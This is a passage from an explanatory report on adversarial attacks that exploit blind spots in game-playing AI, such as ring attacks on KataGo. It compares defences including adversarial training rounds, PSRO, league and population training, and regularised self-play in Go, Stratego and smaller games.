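In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The gift attacker then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Adding positions therefore works well against an attack that stays the same, but it did not teach KataGo to judge rings in general. The next ring attacker won 75% of its games at the same number of visits.

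### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it won most of its games at a chosen search depth or reached its compute limit. They started from the June 2022 network and the original ring attacker, and ran nine rounds.

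At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. Its training data included games from all earlier rounds, so the final version also beat every earlier attacker. Later versions of both KataGo and the attacker generally did better against earlier opponents.

But the ninth attacker, trained after KataGo's last round, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including earlier rounds, totaled 26% of KataGo's. All nine attackers used rings and differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player can counter all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

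Some failed attacks again made KataGo seem harder to beat than it was. After rounds five, six and eight, the current attacker did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. The ninth attacker later beat all three of those versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck.

The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended version, equivalent to a lead of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had chosen the share of attack games partly to limit this decline. In preliminary tests, a larger share often weakened KataGo's general play, while a much smaller one slowed its progress against the attacker.

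The ninth attacker had an advantage over an outsider because it had trained against every earlier version. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers that had never played the versions from the intermediate rounds. At 512 visits, one won 81% of its games with 5% as much training as KataGo, and the other won 91% with 9% as much. At 4,096 visits, they won 4% and 5% of their games.

The defence therefore increased the compute needed to train a successful attacker only when KataGo searched more deeply. At 256 visits, one of the new attackers won over 60% of games after the equivalent of 500 days on one V100 processor, which was faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended network after about 2,200 such days. Against the defended network, the ninth attacker won 59%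 after more than 7,300, and neither of the new attackers made much progress.

Tseng and colleagues find that each defence made attacks harder, but that attackers still have the advantage. Defending against a known attack took little computation. KataGo's nine rounds of extra training used 282 V100 processor-days, while the attackers' training used 5,114, about 18 times as much. Faster ways of finding attacks would let KataGo train against many more of them. Another idea is to keep updating the program while an attacker learns to exploit it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

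### Transformers and mixed networks

Tseng and colleagues also trained the transformer-based Go program mentioned earlier, to test whether a different network design would evaluate rings correctly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals.

A retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against the transformer program at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The attackers had trained for longer than the transformer program, so these results are weak evidence of how much training such an attack needs. A much larger transformer might still avoid the error.

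With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that always faces an opponent with the same habits may learn to judge groups in a way that fails on rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that the error can also arise without self-play. They trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one mixing convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players.

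In 24 ring positions from the original attacker's games, the networks predicted who would own the encircled stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to +1. The convolutional network had an average squared error of 2.58, so it typically predicted the wrong owner. Human games presumably contain few such rings too, so the results fit an explanation based on rare positions better than one based on self-play alone.

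The mixed network reduced the error to 1.07. That is a large improvement, but still slightly worse than always answering 0, which would give an error of 1. When play continued from the same positions, the original attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Every game began with the ring already on the board, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against either network. The test therefore doesn't show how well the mixed network would defend against an attacker trained to beat it.

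### Policy-space response oracles

Attack and defence can also involve a whole population of agents. The best-known method of this kind is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It builds on an older algorithm, double oracle, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe. PSRO works as follows:

1. Start with a few agents and record the average result of every pairing.
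2. Treat the choice of agent as a game of its own, and calculate its equilibrium. This gives a mixture of agents that no agent in the population can exploit.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture, with one opponent drawn from it at the start of each game.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

In rock–paper–scissors, suppose the population contains only an agent that plays rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the population. Paper beats rock, so the new equilibrium is all paper, and the next best response is scissors. Once the population contains all three agents, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new agent can beat it on average. A learner that trains only against its latest opponent would move from scissors back to rock and repeat the cycle.

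Double oracle eventually finds an equilibrium because it calculates each best response exactly. PSRO has to learn its best responses, so it can miss some. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

full exploitability = exploitability within the population + gap from undiscovered strategies

Suppose the best reply in a population of Go programs gains 0.05 against the mixture, while an undiscovered ring attacker would gain 0.95. Testing only against programs in the population would then understate the possible gain by 0.90. PSRO could remove a ring error only if one of its best-response runs found the attack.

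Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO with six other methods on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They did about 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In a fourth, it found an equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings. The lowest exploitability generally came from ordinary self-play methods that adjust move probabilities gradually and reward the agent for varying its play.

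This doesn't show that PSRO is a poor method in general. Each new member of the population needs its own training run, so PSRO may need far more than 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version, although dozens of variants exist. They acknowledge that longer runs or other settings could change the ranking.

### AlphaStar's league and smaller populations

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for StarCraft II, in a league of agents with different goals. Main agents learned to beat the whole league, which included frozen copies of earlier agents. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to be strong players in general. Frozen copies of them joined the league, so the main agents had to keep defending against attacks on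 the weaknesses the exploiters had found.

AlphaStar reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, in matches against people. Those matches measure its strength against humans, but not how much a best response would gain against it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) studied a simpler kind of population, training one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then tested the finished agents by training new attackers against them. Every opponent received as much training as the main agent, so the total training was n + 1 times the main agent's own.

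In Laser Tag, a game in which two players try to hit each other with a beam, agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to a new attacker that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. When the defender trained against 80 opponents, the attacker needed almost twice as many steps, but training the defence took 81 times as many. The attacker's training therefore fell from about 60% of the defender's total to about 1.5%.

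The results also varied a lot between runs. Some agents trained by ordinary self-play were hard to exploit, and attackers sometimes got worse against them with further training. Attackers that kept training against the population-trained agents eventually beat them on average.

In the second game, Simple Push, one player tries to work out which of two landmarks is the target while the other tries to mislead it. Two opponents were enough to make attacks much harder, with attackers needing at least as many training steps as the main agent. Adding more opponents, up to 16, brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them. They leave open how many opponents a more complex game would need.

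Some of the gains may be possible without training a population of agents. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests VRPO, a modified self-play method, in mid-sized games where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Agents trained with VRPO were more than 15% less exploitable than those trained with the other self-play methods tested, and VRPO used about 5% more computation. Training dozens of opponents takes far more computation than that, but an agent can still be easy to exploit after a reduction of this size.

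### Equilibrium-seeking methods in Stratego

Stratego players can't see which pieces their opponent has placed where, so predictable play is easy to punish. Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in such games, as in rock–paper–scissors. The most successful Stratego programs prevent this with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly or becoming too predictable. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy π to maximise

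E_π[q] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the average value q of the moves that π would choose. The second term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, such as one that plays every move equally often, and the third penalises distance from the current policy π_t. Both distances are measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which was also used in the tic-tac-toe tests.

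Against the earlier rock–paper–scissors agent that plays rock half the time, paper, rock and scissors are worth 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so the best response always plays paper. With α = 1, an even reference policy and no third term, the formula gives 42% paper, 33% rock and 25% scissors, which favours paper without making the policy completely predictable.

DeepMind's program DeepNash used a related method. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it won nearly every match against existing Stratego programs and reached third place on the online platform Gravon. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer, who worked on the project, expected DeepNash to do very well in a world championship.

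The training of Ataraxos, the later Stratego program, starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* puts the cost of this training at a few thousand dollars. Besides its match against Pim Niemeijer, Ataraxos played 40 games against people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship and won 38. Few of them could have had time to study how it plays, so these games are better evidence of strength than of robustness.

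Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO and DeepNash's method could each make Go programs more robust. But the main problem in Go seems to be rare positions rather than circular learning. Regularisation could still help by making unlikely moves more common. If it raised the probability of each exact move in the toy game from 1% to 3%, the full refutation would occur 27 times as often, though a run of thirty accurate moves would still be extremely rare.

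### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what the developer needs to know beforehand and in what they cost:

| Remedy | What it needs | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of earlier positions | Positions that self-play or search has reached | Small |
| Replaying surprising games | Usually a training game whose result reveals the error | About 3% more time with a medium-sized network, 25% with a small one |
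| Added trouble positions | Knowledge of the error | A few tenths of a percent of training games |
| Rounds of attack and defence | An attacker that keeps finding weaknesses | About 18 times as much computation for attack as for defence |
| Population of n opponents | Opponents that differ enough from one another | n times the main agent's training |
| PSRO | Training that finds good best responses | A training run for each new agent |
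| Regularised self-play | Suitable penalty settings | Small, apart from finding the settings |

Adding positions to the training takes the least compute of any way to correct an error that someone has already found, and it combines well with attack training. Tseng and colleagues' gift attacker took the equivalent of about 1,900 days on one V100 processor to train, but once it had exposed the error, a small number of added games stopped it. VISA-VIS needs no attacker, but it depends on disagreements between a program's policy and its values, and in most ring games both seem to favour the same mistake until just before the capture.

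Methods that don't require knowing the error in advance would be more useful against unknown blind spots, but the evidence for them comes mostly from small games or from matches that measure playing strength. Researchers could test these methods directly in Go by training one program with ordinary self-play and another with a population or regularisation, using the same total computation and no added ring positions. They could then train new attackers against both programs with the same budget, and repeat this from several starting points in case one attack gets stuck.
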